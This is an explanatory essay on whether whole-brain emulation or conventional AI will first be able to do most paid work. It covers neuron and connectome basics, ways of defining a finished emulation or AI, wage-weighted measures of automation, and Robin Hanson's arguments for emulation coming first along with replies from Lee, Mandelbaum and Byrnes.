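# Whole-brain emulation or conventional AI: which could do most paid work first?

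## Two routes to machine labour and the argument about their order

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing a brain on a computer. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, build a model from the scan and run it. If the model were faithful enough, it would behave much as the original did and could in principle do the same job. Conventional AI aims to do much of the same work with software that engineers program and train without copying any particular brain. People who study the future of AI have long asked which route will do most paid work first, and they usually answer conventional AI.

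Emulation has two standard references. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a roadmap, drawn up after a workshop in Oxford, of the technologies a human emulation would need and the milestones on the way to one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress on emulation in the roundworm, larval zebrafish, fruit fly, mouse and human.

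### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A neuron is a signalling cell of the brain. It typically has a cell body, many branches that receive signals, and one long fibre, the axon, that sends them on. Signals from other neurons raise or lower the small voltage across the cell's outer membrane. When the voltage rises past a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along the axon. Spikes depend on ion channels, which are protein pores in the membrane that open and close to control the flow of charged atoms. The mix of channels affects how easily a neuron fires and how quickly it recovers.

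A synapse is a junction through which one neuron affects another. At most synapses, an electrical spike reaching the end of the axon triggers the release of a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, into a very narrow gap. The neurotransmitter attaches to receptors, which are proteins on the receiving neuron, and the receptors change that neuron's voltage. Depending on the synapse, this makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire, and the strength of the effect depends partly on the type and number of receptors. Neurons also signal through gap junctions, where current passes directly from cell to cell, and through neuromodulators such as dopamine, which are chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond.

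The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A 2026 forum post, *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition*, puts the number of synapses at 170 trillion, or roughly 2,000 per neuron. Max Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* gives figures that imply 3,000 to 6,000 per neuron, so the total could be up to three times larger. The mouse has about 70 million neurons, the fruit fly 140,000, and the roundworm *C. elegans* 302.

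A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a brain and the synapses between them. It is like a radio's wiring diagram that shows every wire but omits most of the component values. An engineer could use the diagram to see which part feeds which, but not to predict the sound. Predicting what a brain will do requires both the connectome and knowledge of how each neuron responds to its inputs.

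Brains also change as they work, which biologists call plasticity. The rules by which neurons and synapses change with experience are the brain's learning rules. Signalling takes milliseconds, while synapses strengthen or weaken briefly over hundreds of milliseconds to seconds, and more lastingly over minutes to hours. Over days to weeks, the brain grows new synapses and prunes old ones, which changes the connectome. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* adds that the slower the process, the more complicated the molecular machinery it depends on and the less well biologists understand it. A scan records the brain at a single instant, but a worker has to keep learning afterwards.

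### The stages of an emulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run software written for another by reproducing that machine's inner workings. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the idea to brains. An emulation reproduces the internal chain of cause and effect down to a chosen level of detail, the finest biological structure that the model represents, whereas a simulation reproduces outward results.

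Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation more strictly. Suppose a system has an internal state x, receives inputs I and produces outputs O. At each moment it moves to a new state by a rule, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output depends on its state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F and f are the same rule, apart from a relabelling of the states. Real brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so Sandberg and Bostrom relax this requirement for practical purposes. The model has to stay within the range of what that brain might have done, but need not match it spike for spike.

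Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the stored memory or report that there was none. Usage is looser outside the technical literature. Schons, who led the 2025 report, has said that language models are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. But Schons told the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, in May 2026 that "in a sense" they are.

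Making an emulation begins with a scan that destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the brain chemically after death, then slice it or swell it in a gel, and image it with microscopes in enough detail to show single synapses.

The next step is tracing, in which software follows each neuron through the stack of images and marks the synapses. People then correct the software's mistakes, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome. The 2008 roadmap includes tracing in a larger task called "translation", which also covers identifying each cell's type and estimating the numbers that the model will need.

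Modelling turns each neuron into equations. In the simplest models, a digital neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the sum crosses a threshold. More detailed models divide the cell into compartments and follow the ion channels in each. According to Schons, even one digital neuron with a few synapses has at least hundreds of adjustable numbers, and detailed models often have millions. To set these numbers, researchers record living neurons with electrodes or with proteins that glow when a cell is active. They then adjust the equations until the digital neuron behaves like the recorded one. The recording therefore has to happen before the scan or use other animals whose neurons are similar enough.

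Running the model takes processors and memory. The developers also have to supply either a robot or a simulated body and surroundings, because a brain without a body receives no sights or sounds and can't move anything.

In the last stage, researchers test the model by comparing its activity with recordings they kept back from the fitting, and its behaviour with the animal's. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an animal before scanning it and then checking whether the emulation still shows the trained response. A mismatch may come from a missing structure, too few recordings or the wrong kind of model, and the researchers have to find out which.

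This long procedure is attractive because it may not require anyone to understand how a brain produces intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that a complete inventory of the brain's parts, and of the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, would be enough to emulate it, since intelligence would come out of the parts' interaction. They allow that the builders need some understanding of function, if only to recognise which data matter and whether a test has succeeded.

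### Conventional AI, narrow and general

Most leading AI systems today are artificial neural networks. Their units multiply incoming numbers by adjustable weights, add them up and pass on the result. Training uses examples, or rewards for good results, to adjust the weights gradually until the network's outputs improve. The name can be confusing, because the units were inspired by neurons but the weights are not copied from a brain. In most such systems, training and use are also separate phases, whereas a brain learns and works at the same time. Schons compares artificial networks and brains to aeroplanes and birds, which both fly, though aeroplanes use jet engines and metal frames instead of feathers and muscle.

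Some systems fall between the two routes. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Katja Grace's 2014 summary of a chapter in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, describes copying the brain as a matter of degree. Very close copying produces an emulation, while a system that borrows a few insights from neuroscience may end up quite unlike a human mind. Systems of the second kind count here as conventional AI because they copy no particular brain.

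Narrow AI handles one task or a limited range of tasks. The label suited the systems of the 2010s fairly well. One program played Go, another recognised faces, a third recommended films, and a company that wanted a new task done usually had to build or train a new system. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, written mostly in 2014, recalls encountering machine learning as a student in the previous decade and finding it "just a computer scientist's version of statistics", far from the general intelligence people speculated about. Tomasik later came to see the gap as one of degree, and thought broad AI might emerge from a great deal of narrow work combined in the right way.

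Today's leading models no longer fit the label, because the same model may draft a contract, fix a program and translate a letter without retraining. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is about such "general-purpose" systems. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) page describes them as systems that can do many different tasks, including writing, coding, translating and generating images. General AI means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. "General-purpose" is a weaker description, because a system may attempt almost any office task and still do many of them badly.

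If AI comes to do most paid work, it may do so as thousands of specialised programs, a handful of general models, or a mixture of the two. Arguments made in the 2010s about whether narrow AI or emulation would come first can therefore be restated for conventional AI as a whole.

### The argument in numbered premises

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap already named AI as a technology that could overtake emulation. Opinion on emulation has varied a good deal with the audience. Grace's summary reports a survey in which Bostrom and Müller asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Whole-brain emulation was picked by 46% of participants at conferences on general AI, but by nobody among the hundred most-cited AI researchers. More recently, *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* took the sceptical view that a human emulation is unlikely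 to exist before general AI does, though the economist Robin Hanson expected the reverse in *Researcher Returns Diminish*.

The version at issue here runs as follows.

1. Emulation needs scanning and cell models that rest on molecular biology.
2. Conventional AI needs mainly computing, which people designed and can change quickly.
3. AI can take over work task by task, while an emulation earns little until it is nearly complete.
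4. So AI does most paid work first.

Premise 1 rests on the information that images of brain tissue leave out. Two synapses can look the same under an electron microscope and contain different receptors. Zanichelli and colleagues list the identity of neurotransmitters, the types of receptor and the distribution of ion channels among the features that such images barely capture. These features affect how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires. The data are also scarce. According to the companion website to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a few thousand laboratories worldwide produce them. How far the premise holds depends on how much detail an emulation needs. If a crude digital neuron were good enough, an emulator could ignore much of the chemistry. Testing the premise therefore means asking first how much biology a model has to represent, then what scanning and tracing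 can recover, and then how well cell models predict responses and learning. Emulations of worms, flies, fish and mice combine the answers to these questions.

Premise 2 is a claim about both engineering and markets. Chip designers know what every part of a chip is for because people put it there, and programmers can change software and see the result the same day, but nobody wrote a specification for the neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom sorted the technologies that emulation needs by the forces that drive them. Mass markets pay for faster computers, while research grants and niche uses pay for microscopy and computational neuroscience. Some needs are almost unique to emulation, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks or inferring a cell's function from its image. These have few researchers and weak backing, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought them the hardest to forecast. Cheaper computing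 helps both routes, so the premise is about what else each one needs. Testing it means asking whether copying brain cells is harder than replacing what brains do, and how fast computing and molecular biology have each advanced.

Premise 3 concerns the income each route can earn before it is finished. A program that only sorts invoices can already earn money, but a perfect scan of an accountant's brain can't do any of the accountant's work without working cell models. Hanson, in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, calls emulations "an all-or-nothing tech" and describes other software as taking over mental work gradually. A comment under *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compares emulation to picking the lock on a store of someone else's advanced technology, where years of improving the lockpicks yield none of the goods until the lock opens. Unfinished emulations may still pay for themselves in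 other ways, for instance as test beds for drugs, but the premise covers only income from doing people's jobs. Checking it requires settling what counts as finished on each route, and then measuring how much paid work AI already does in its unfinished state.

The argument's conclusion compares two dates, but none of its premises includes a date. A harder route can still finish first if it starts closer to the goal or attracts far more money. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* concedes that spending on the scale of present AI budgets would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but considers such spending unlikely before general AI arrives. The argument therefore also needs an estimate of when each route will finish and how uncertain both dates are.

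## Deciding what counts as finished on each route

The forecast date for either route depends heavily on what "finished" means. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The questions are almost the same, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, yet the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. Respondents who got the occupation question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them more cautious. Both forecasts are dated, because AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, but a gap of almost 70 years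 between such similar questions is a good reason to define "finished" before estimating a date.

### Simulation, emulation and employment

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model of a brain a simulation if it matches the brain's outputs, and an emulation if it also reproduces the cause and effect behind them. Their language model trained on a diary is a simulation because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

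Zanichelli and colleagues also set a lower bound, the "minimal brain emulation", and grade models on seven scales that run from pure simulation towards full emulation. At the emulation end, a model has an accurate connectome, diverse cell types, neurons divided into compartments, interacting neuromodulators and connections that grow and disappear. "Whole brain" means at least 90% of the neurons, so a human model could lack 8.6 billion of them and still qualify. A model can meet the lower bound without being accurate, because they measure faithfulness separately, and they report that the field has no standard tests for it.

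Emulation researchers judge a model by how it works inside, while AI researchers mostly judge a system by its results. *Position* (2023), a paper on levels of general AI, argues that AI need not work like a brain, because language models succeed without learning as people do. Comparing how much paid work each route could do means judging both by results.

Sandberg and Bostrom list a suitable criterion, "social role-fit emulation", which a model meets if it can perform all the tasks of some normal human job. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview with a neuroscientist who works on emulation, Muehlhauser adopted it as a working definition to set aside questions of consciousness and personal identity. The 2008 roadmap concentrates on lower levels of success because Sandberg and Bostrom found this one hard to turn into a test. They also thought emulation had a well-defined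 goal, whereas AI researchers had no clear measure of their distance from success. For paid work, that contrast has largely reversed. AI researchers can now test systems on real commissioned jobs, while emulation researchers still disagree about which biological details a model needs.

### Four choices that define a finished emulation

*A generic brain or a particular person.* Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation with the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity from one that also keeps most of an individual's memories and skills. A generic emulation might need years of schooling before it could do a job, while a copy of a bookkeeper would already be trained. The employer wouldn't care which bookkeeper it was, and the developers could run as many copies as they had computers for. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* also mentions the possibility of cruder copies that can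 do only some human tasks and are alien in other ways. If such copies could earn money, emulation would be less of an all-or-nothing technology than Hanson supposed.

An emulation could be frozen or able to learn. A frozen emulation would keep what the person knew on the day of the scan. It could answer a tax question, but it would form no lasting memory of the client, the manager's corrections or a change in the rules. Its operators could restart it for each short job, which might suit a telephone helpline with a stable script. Most jobs require more learning than that. Zanichelli and colleagues grade learning over seconds, days and years, and an ordinary employee learns over all three.

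AI models have had a related weakness. *A Definition of AGI*, which scores models on ten human mental abilities, singled out long-term memory storage as a critical deficit in models up to GPT-5. But AI developers can retrain a model with the same method they used to make it. The developers of a frozen emulation would have to scan somebody who had learned the new material, or find a substitute for the missing learning rules.

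*Slow or real-time.* Sandberg and Bostrom's definition allows an emulation to run at a different speed from the original. At a thousandth of human speed, an eight-hour working day would take 333 days. That would be too slow for an employer, though a neuroscientist might still count the emulation as finished. A smaller slowdown matters less for work that nobody needs immediately. At a third of human speed, a computer running around the clock would give the emulation 56 hours of experience a week, enough for a full-time job and some sleep, but the emulation still couldn't hold a telephone conversation or drive a car.

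*Possible at any price or cheaper than a worker.* Suppose one emulation costs r dollars per hour of computer time and runs at s times human speed. Scanning the brain and building the model cost F dollars once, and all the copies together deliver N hours of work. The cost of an hour's work is then

r/s + F/N,

and the emulation can undercut a person only if this is less than w, the hourly cost of employing one. If r is $5, s is 0.1 and w is $30, running the emulation costs $50 per hour of work, so it loses even if the scan was free. Copying spreads the cost of the scan over more and more hours, so a very expensive first scan need not matter much. It does nothing for the running cost, which depends largely on how much biology the model includes.

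To compete for most paid work, an emulation has to do what employers expect of a new recruit, including learning the job, and cost less than the recruit would. An emulation that fails on learning or price could still be a major scientific achievement, and a few customers might pay extra for one of a scarce expert.

### What "most economic tasks" means for AI

Forecasters draw the line between capability (what AI systems can do) and adoption (what firms use them for) in different places. Grace and colleagues told respondents to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year, whether or not the laboratory chose to. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, uses a more commercial test, under which AI can "readily" do a task if using it would be profitable and would take less than a year of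 engineering and reorganising.

The gap between capability and adoption can be long. Davidson guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of mental tasks to being able to do them all, but about ten years to go from being used in 20% of economic tasks to being used in more than 95%. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report that economists gave, on average, a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress in capability by 2030. Most still forecast economic growth close to past trends, partly because they expected slow adoption.

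The definition of capability should include price, as it should for emulation. Karger and colleagues asked forecasters to count an ability as achieved only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a standard that is stricter on skill and looser on cost. General AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, but it may cost up to five times as much as human labour. A system could meet that standard and still be too expensive for most employers.

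How much work counts as finished also depends on whether tasks are added up by number or by dollar value. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 240 freelance projects and recorded what each had cost when a professional did it. They count a project as automated only if a reasonable client would accept the AI's work, and they report both the share of projects completed and the dollars earned. The median project cost $200 and the mean was $633, so the cheaper half of the projects accounts for at most 16% of the money. An AI that completed exactly that half would score 50% by number and no more than 16% by value.

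For a question about paid work, weighting tasks by wages is better than counting them, because a count depends on how finely the tasks are divided. Splitting "prepare the accounts" into five entries would count that work five times. But wages shift as automation proceeds. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, explain that removing an occupation's simpler tasks leaves more expert work and tends to raise pay, while removing its hardest tasks lets more people do the job and tends to lower it. The weights should therefore come from a fixed, fairly recent year. Davidson suggests that machines may already have automated more than 80% of the mental tasks people did in 1700, when most people farmed, so automation measured against that year's tasks would have passed the halfway mark long ago.

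Whether to include physical work may decide the result by itself. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* used a language model to sort the tasks in a US government database of occupations and classed 34% as possible to do remotely. It also cites an earlier study by the economists Dingel and Neiman, who found that 37% of US jobs, carrying 46% of wages, could be done entirely from home. The two studies used different methods, and the pandemic broadened ideas of what could be done from home. But on all three figures, an AI that did every remote task perfectly would fall short of half the economy. An emulation would face the same limit, because it would also need a robot body to do physical work. Desk work alone is therefore a cleaner test of the two routes.

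A collection of narrow systems could pass that test. Davidson's definition of general AI allows many systems working together, and RethinkX's *Myth* (2026), from a think tank that expects rapid disruption, argues that machines can transform labour without any one of them being general. But a person may remain necessary even after AI has taken over most of the tasks on the list. Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* points out that two occupations with the same average exposure to AI can differ greatly, because the exposure may be concentrated in a few tasks in one and spread across the whole job in the other. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher estimated when AI would complete several of their own work tasks well enough to use, but added that they wouldn't necessarily lose their job as a result. If people still check the output and carry it from one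 system to the next, they are doing paid work that AI hasn't automated.

### One AI in an economy of ten tasks

Take an invented economy with ten tasks. An AI can do six of them at acceptable quality and for less than a worker costs.

| Task | Share of wages | Kind of work | Can the AI do it? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Entering data | 3% | Desk | Yes |
| Scheduling | 3% | Desk | Yes |
| Answering routine enquiries | 4% | Desk | Yes |
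| Drafting standard letters | 5% | Desk | Yes |
| Bookkeeping | 6% | Desk | Yes |
| Writing routine software | 9% | Desk | Yes |
| Negotiating contracts | 12% | Desk | No |
| Managing staff | 16% | Desk | No |
| Repairing buildings | 20% | Physical | No |
| Nursing | 22% | Physical | No |

By task count, the AI scores six out of ten, or 60%, and passes the 50% line. By wages, it scores 3 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 9 = 30% and fails. Desk work makes up 58% of wages, so if only desk work counts, the AI scores 30/58, or about 52%, and passes. If firms have handed over only half of the work in each of the six tasks, adoption is 15% of all wages, or 26% of desk wages, and fails on both measures.

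A learning emulation of a versatile office worker might do all eight desk tasks. If it cost less than each task's wage, the share of the economy's wages paid for work it could do would go from zero to 58%. If it cost twice those wages, it would get almost none of that work, even with the same abilities.

### Using the same line for both routes

The question of which route *could* do most paid work first is about capability. A route can reasonably be counted as finished when it can do the tasks that accounted for more than half of desk-work wages in a fixed year, such as 2025, at a quality customers accept and for less than a worker costs. To meet this standard, an emulation has to learn and run fast enough for the job, while AI may use any mixture of general and narrow systems. Adoption comes later, when employers give a route that share of the work.

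The most damaging error is to compare a laboratory demonstration on one route with full adoption on the other. Emulation looks early if we date it from the first human brain model to run, whatever it costs, and date AI from the year when most firms have handed over their desk work. Comparing an AI's test score with a mature market in emulated workers biases the comparison toward AI just as much.

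Partial results in emulation are also easy to mistake for a finished emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom count a complete brain scan as a milestone but not yet an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues describe simulations that approach the human brain in scale but simplify its biology, and that tested whether the hardware could handle the load. The usual mistake with AI is to hold it to a higher standard than emulation. Critics ask AI to beat the best professionals, or to mend pipes in addition to writing reports, when they would accept an emulation of an average clerk.

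Updating the wage weights as pay changes also produces a false result. Suppose AI lowers the total pay for its six tasks in the invented economy from 30 units to 5, while the other tasks still pay 70. The AI's share, measured by current wages, falls from 30% to about 7%, even though it can still do all six tasks.

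## Is it easier to copy brain cells or to replace what brains do?

Robin Hanson, who spent nine years in AI research before becoming an economist, has made the fullest case that emulation will come first. The essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994) set out the idea, and *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy of emulated workers, or "ems", builds on it. Hanson could accept that engineers understand computers far better than cells, because on this view the hard part of conventional AI is knowing what to program the computer to do.

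### Porting a brain

Hanson's 1994 essay compares emulation to porting, which means moving a program to a different kind of computer. A programmer who knows the program's language can translate it line by line without understanding what the whole program does. Writing a new program for the same job, which Hanson likens to conventional AI, requires knowing how to do the job. In a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of small parts such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. The builders need a model of each part that is accurate enough for the assembled model to behave broadly as the original brain did. Hanson argues that such models should exist, because physics and biochemistry act locally and brains keep working despite small disturbances, but he concedes that they might be hard to find.

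*Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, a later post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, compares what each route has to replace. Conventional AI needs algorithms that can do nearly everything useful a brain does, while emulation needs only models of how brain cells take in signals, change their internal state and send signals out. Those models can omit the other things real cells do, such as reproducing and defending themselves.

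Emulation also needs scans and computers. Hanson included these in the same comparison because simpler cells would require less detailed scans and smaller computers. The question is then whether the best substitute for a brain is more complex than the best substitute for a brain cell. A brain can't be simpler than the cells it contains, but Hanson allowed that a substitute for a brain could be simpler than a substitute for a cell. For that to be true, intelligence would have to be much simpler than evolution's way of producing it, and cells would have to be almost impossible to simplify. Hanson bet against that combination because people do a very wide range of tasks, and even if a simple system could do each one, it might take a complex system to do them all.

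### Ears, drugs and the physics a cell can ignore

The writer Timothy B. Lee objected that software can emulate a computer only because the computer's designers wrote down which details matter, and that nobody did this for the brain. Lee argued that any model of a nerve will leave something out, and that the small errors will grow in a whole brain, as they do in a long-range weather forecast.

Hanson replied in *Signal Mappers Decouple* that evolution, like an engineer, had to insulate the brain's signals from most of the brain's other physics, which he calls decoupling. A signal processor such as the brain has to maintain a particular relation between its inputs and outputs. Like any physical device, it can vary in vastly more ways than its job involves, and it would be useless if all that variation reached the output. Weather has no such job, so nothing has insulated a storm's path from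 small gusts.

Sandberg and Bostrom's notation can express the claim if x covers only the parts of a cell's state that carry signals, and p stands for everything else about its physical condition. In general the next state depends on both, and on the inputs I:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t), p(t)).

The cell is decoupled if ordinary changes in p barely affect the result. A builder can then drop p and use the model x(t+1) ≈ f(I, x(t)), which may be far smaller.

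As evidence, Hanson pointed to the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears, which work without simulating the biology of a natural ear. He expected artificial eyes to follow. People also keep functioning after a knock on the head, and they can do most of what most jobs require after moderate doses of drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters. Hanson wanted a substitute worker rather than an exact replica, so an emulation that worked as well as a mildly drugged brain would be enough.

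The ear is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee pointed out that engineers had known how to turn sound into electrical signals for more than a century. They worked out what an ear does and built a device that does the same job in a different way. This supports Hanson's claim that much of the ear's biology is dispensable. But the engineers succeeded by replacing a function, as conventional AI does, and nobody has a comparable account of what most of the brain's circuits do.

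In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum reads the evidence from drugs differently, stressing that they can quickly bring on sleep, excitement or hallucinations, probably without altering the connectome. In the roundworm, neuromodulators act on every neuron and synapse. They can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, or silence a whole circuit. Hanson and Mandelbaum are both right about the facts. A moderate dose shifts a chemical system that is still present and working, but a model built from the connectome alone lacks that system. Neuromodulator levels therefore belong in x, and a builder who treats them as part of p will get the wrong behaviour. Hanson warned in the 1994 essay that early uploads would probably go mad if their models got details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong.

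Decoupling gives a good reason to think that most of a cell's physics doesn't matter, but it doesn't identify the part that does. Hanson admitted that he didn't know how many signal dimensions a brain has. On Econlib (2012), the economist Bryan Caplan called Hanson's theories of minds as signal processors "just eccentric tautologies". That is too harsh, since the claim that x is small could turn out false. But if "signal" means whatever affects the output, then by definition a model needs only the signals, and biologists still have to find them.

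### Does emulation need a conceptual breakthrough?

Mandelbaum mainly disputes the idea that emulation is an engineering project with a clear goal that researchers could reach by improving existing tools. Mandelbaum argues that builders can do without understanding the whole mind only if the relevant properties are visible at the level of neurons and their connections. The further below that level those properties lie, the more the builders have to know and record. If the model had to match the brain molecule for molecule, the project would be hopeless for the foreseeable future.

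Mandelbaum adds an argument from consciousness. On one theory, only the right biology can produce conscious feeling. An upload without feelings might have no desires, and without desires it might do nothing at all. For paid work, this adds little to the point about neuromodulators. If a model omits the chemistry behind motivation, it will probably work poorly whichever theory of consciousness is true. A model that reproduces the chemistry's effects on every cell should be able to work, whether or not it feels anything.

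Lee doubted that a breakthrough would come at all. Human engineers like systems that are easy to reason about, but natural selection doesn't favor brains that are easy to simulate, so Lee argued that brains probably have some features that computers can't simulate efficiently. Lee's example was protein folding, which biologists understood well in principle but still couldn't compute. The example no longer works well, because trained networks have since learned to predict the folded shapes of a great many proteins without simulating the folding. The general point about evolution still holds, but it shows only that brains might be hard to simulate, because natural selection doesn't favor brains that are hard to simulate either.

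Neuroscientist Daniel Levitin argued in his *Wall Street Journal* review of *The Age of Em* that if human emulation were as close as the book needed it to be, somebody should already have emulated an ant's brain, a Venus flytrap, or even tree bark. Hanson quoted this in *Tyler Says Never Ems* and treated it as a worry about timing only. Levitin agreed in a comment under the post, explaining that the published review had left out a line saying he was "only quibbling about the time scale not the substance".

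Levitin's test suits Hanson's argument particularly well. If modelling cells is the main difficulty, good cell models should make it possible to emulate small brains long before large ones, because small brains need far less scanning and computing. Mandelbaum notes that researchers published the roundworm's connectome in 1986 and still have little idea what its connections do. The roundworm's nervous system is so small that a lack of scanning or computing capacity is unlikely to be the reason.

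### Hanson's dates

Hanson's *The Age of Em* put emulation "within roughly a century or so". Hanson later explained that he gave the figure because readers kept asking for one, and that little in the book depended on it. Its analysis did depend on emulations causing the next upheaval on the scale of the farming or industrial revolutions, whenever that came. He also argued that if the future deserves a hundred books, one can reasonably cover a scenario with a 1% chance.

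The book gave higher odds than that, with at least a 5% chance that its analysis would usefully describe the future, or 30% if its main assumptions held. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson raised the 5% to 80%. But the time limit on the bet he offered there starts when an em becomes as cheap as the median human worker, so the bet sets no date for the first em.

Hanson was much more definite about the order. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he argued that ems would come before conventional human-level AI even if ems took many centuries. He based his estimate for conventional AI on what AI researchers reported. The median respondent expected machines to match people in about forty years, but researchers described progress in their own subfields over the previous twenty years as five to ten times slower than that forecast implied. At that rate, a typical subfield would need two to four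 centuries, which is the range Hanson gave. In 2019, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, his estimate was still at least a century and perhaps several.

The two forecasts put emulation a century away and AI two to four centuries away, so the case for emulation coming first depended heavily on pessimism about AI. If the estimate for AI falls to a few decades, AI comes first even if the estimate for emulation doesn't change.

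### Why a bigger part can be easier to replace

Steven Byrnes, who writes about brain-like AI, starts from an idea similar to Hanson's but reaches the opposite conclusion. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* argues that the brain's mechanisms may be extremely complicated while the useful things they do are simple enough to program.

The first example is a circuit that Adrian Thompson produced in 1996 by configuring a chip with a process modelled on evolution. It used just 37 logic gates to perform a task that seemed beyond so few components. The circuit exploited the chip's stray physics, apparently including electromagnetic effects between components, and behaved differently on nominally identical chips. It was therefore an evolved signal processor that didn't decouple. Byrnes expects neurons to have dozens of such side channels, which evolution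 has used in places. Hanson had allowed for exceptions, but thought them rare and had in mind devices that need a source of randomness. One could reply on Hanson's behalf that Thompson's circuit suited one particular chip, while a brain has to grow afresh in every individual and keep working through fevers and injuries, so evolution should have weeded out many of the more fragile tricks.

Byrnes's second example is harder to answer. A lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons, produces a rhythm. Byrnes quotes the book *The Idea of the Brain*, which reports that researchers still can't completely explain how the cluster works, despite having a full wiring diagram and decades of recordings and computer models. Yet a programmer can produce a rhythm with a single line of code.

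Hanson and Byrnes agree that what a part does can be much simpler than how it does it. Hanson applies this only to individual cells, but it can also apply to whole circuits. The job of the lobster's thirty-cell circuit is simpler than any accurate model of its cells. An engineer who can replace the whole circuit therefore doesn't need to model the thirty cells. Someone emulating that particular lobster does, unless they can show that a plain rhythm would work just as well in the circuit's place.

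Developers of conventional AI can also choose which brain functions to replace. Byrnes is most confident that people can program the functions of the neocortex, the large outer part of the brain that learns patterns and makes predictions. The brainstem and hypothalamus, which Byrnes thinks produce instinctive responses, may follow no tidy logic. A tax program can do without most of those responses, but an emulated accountant might be unable to function if they went wrong. Byrnes concluded in the comments that human-level AI would arrive before uploading, and suspected that even a scan of every neuron and synapse would miss enough to change the person.

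The brain's complexity makes emulation harder if it lies inside the cells, but it also makes conventional AI harder if engineers have to reproduce it by hand. It is therefore not a general argument for AI. Tomasik considers the view, associated with Noam Chomsky, that much of human intelligence is finely tuned machinery that evolution built in. If so, AI developers would have to do a great deal of tuning themselves. Tomasik guesses that thousands of developers work on Microsoft Office, which is far simpler than a mammal's brain.

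### The step that failed

Engineers turned out not to need to understand what a brain does in order to create a functional replacement for it. They have to understand the procedure for training a network, and the training then finds the replacement. The finished network may contain an enormous amount of detail that nobody designed or can fully explain. *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* opens by supposing instead that both routes require people to "understand something well enough to create a functional replacement for it".

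This means that a more complex substitute is not necessarily harder to make. Hanson was probably right that a system able to do most human tasks has to be complex, but he was wrong to infer that people would have to supply the complexity themselves, one ability after another, at the pace of the old subfields.

Tomasik quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on a DeepMind program that learned dozens of Atari games from the pixels on the screen, with no adjustment for each game. Yudkowsky took this as evidence against Hanson, who had written that overall architecture mattered much less than "getting lots of detail right". Tomasik was only partly persuaded, because the same program scored nothing on *Montezuma's Revenge* and did worse than people on *Ms. Pac-Man*, which Microsoft researchers later beat by concentrating on that one game. His reply was fair when the evidence consisted of games,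 but it is much less convincing now that general-purpose models do so many kinds of office work.

Hanson was partly right about how AI would progress. *Why Age of Em Will Happen* called it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to find a few key insights and quickly build a system that beats everyone at nearly everything. General models have instead improved through a long series of releases from several companies. But Hanson expected a slow accumulation of many specific tools, which doesn't describe general models either.

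Emulation was attractive because porting a brain would capture a worker's skills without anyone having to understand them. Training conventional AI on text, code and other records of human work does much the same, and those records already exist in a form that computers can read. A reader who commented under *Tyler Says Never Ems* predicted this, asking whether it would be cheaper to train a network or to scan an expert's brain. The reader thought training would probably win because it already worked, whereas scanning needed a new technology.

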